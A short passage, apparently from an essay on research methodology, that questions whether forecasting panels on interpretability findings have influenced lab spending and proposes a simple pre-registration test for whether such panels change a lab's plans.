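Nobody appears to have run a calibrated panel on interpretability findings, so no lab can have changed its spending because of one. The COVID-19 study proposes using forecasts to direct replication money, but a proposal isn't evidence that this works. DeepMind's team explained its decision in words. For example, it said it puts "enough probability" on AGI (AI with roughly human-level general abilities) within two to five years to favour work that would be useful by then. The 45% probability shown on the post's page on the forum LessWrong is the price in a prediction market on whether the post would be among the site's top fifty for 2025, so it measures the post's popularity, not whether its claims are true.

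A lab could test with little effort whether panels affect its decisions. Before a panel answers, the research lead would write down the lab's plan for the next six months and which probabilities would change it. The lab could then check whether the plan changed and, a year or two later, whether the change was good. If ten panels in a row left the plan unchanged, the lab should stop commissioning them and pay for replications instead.
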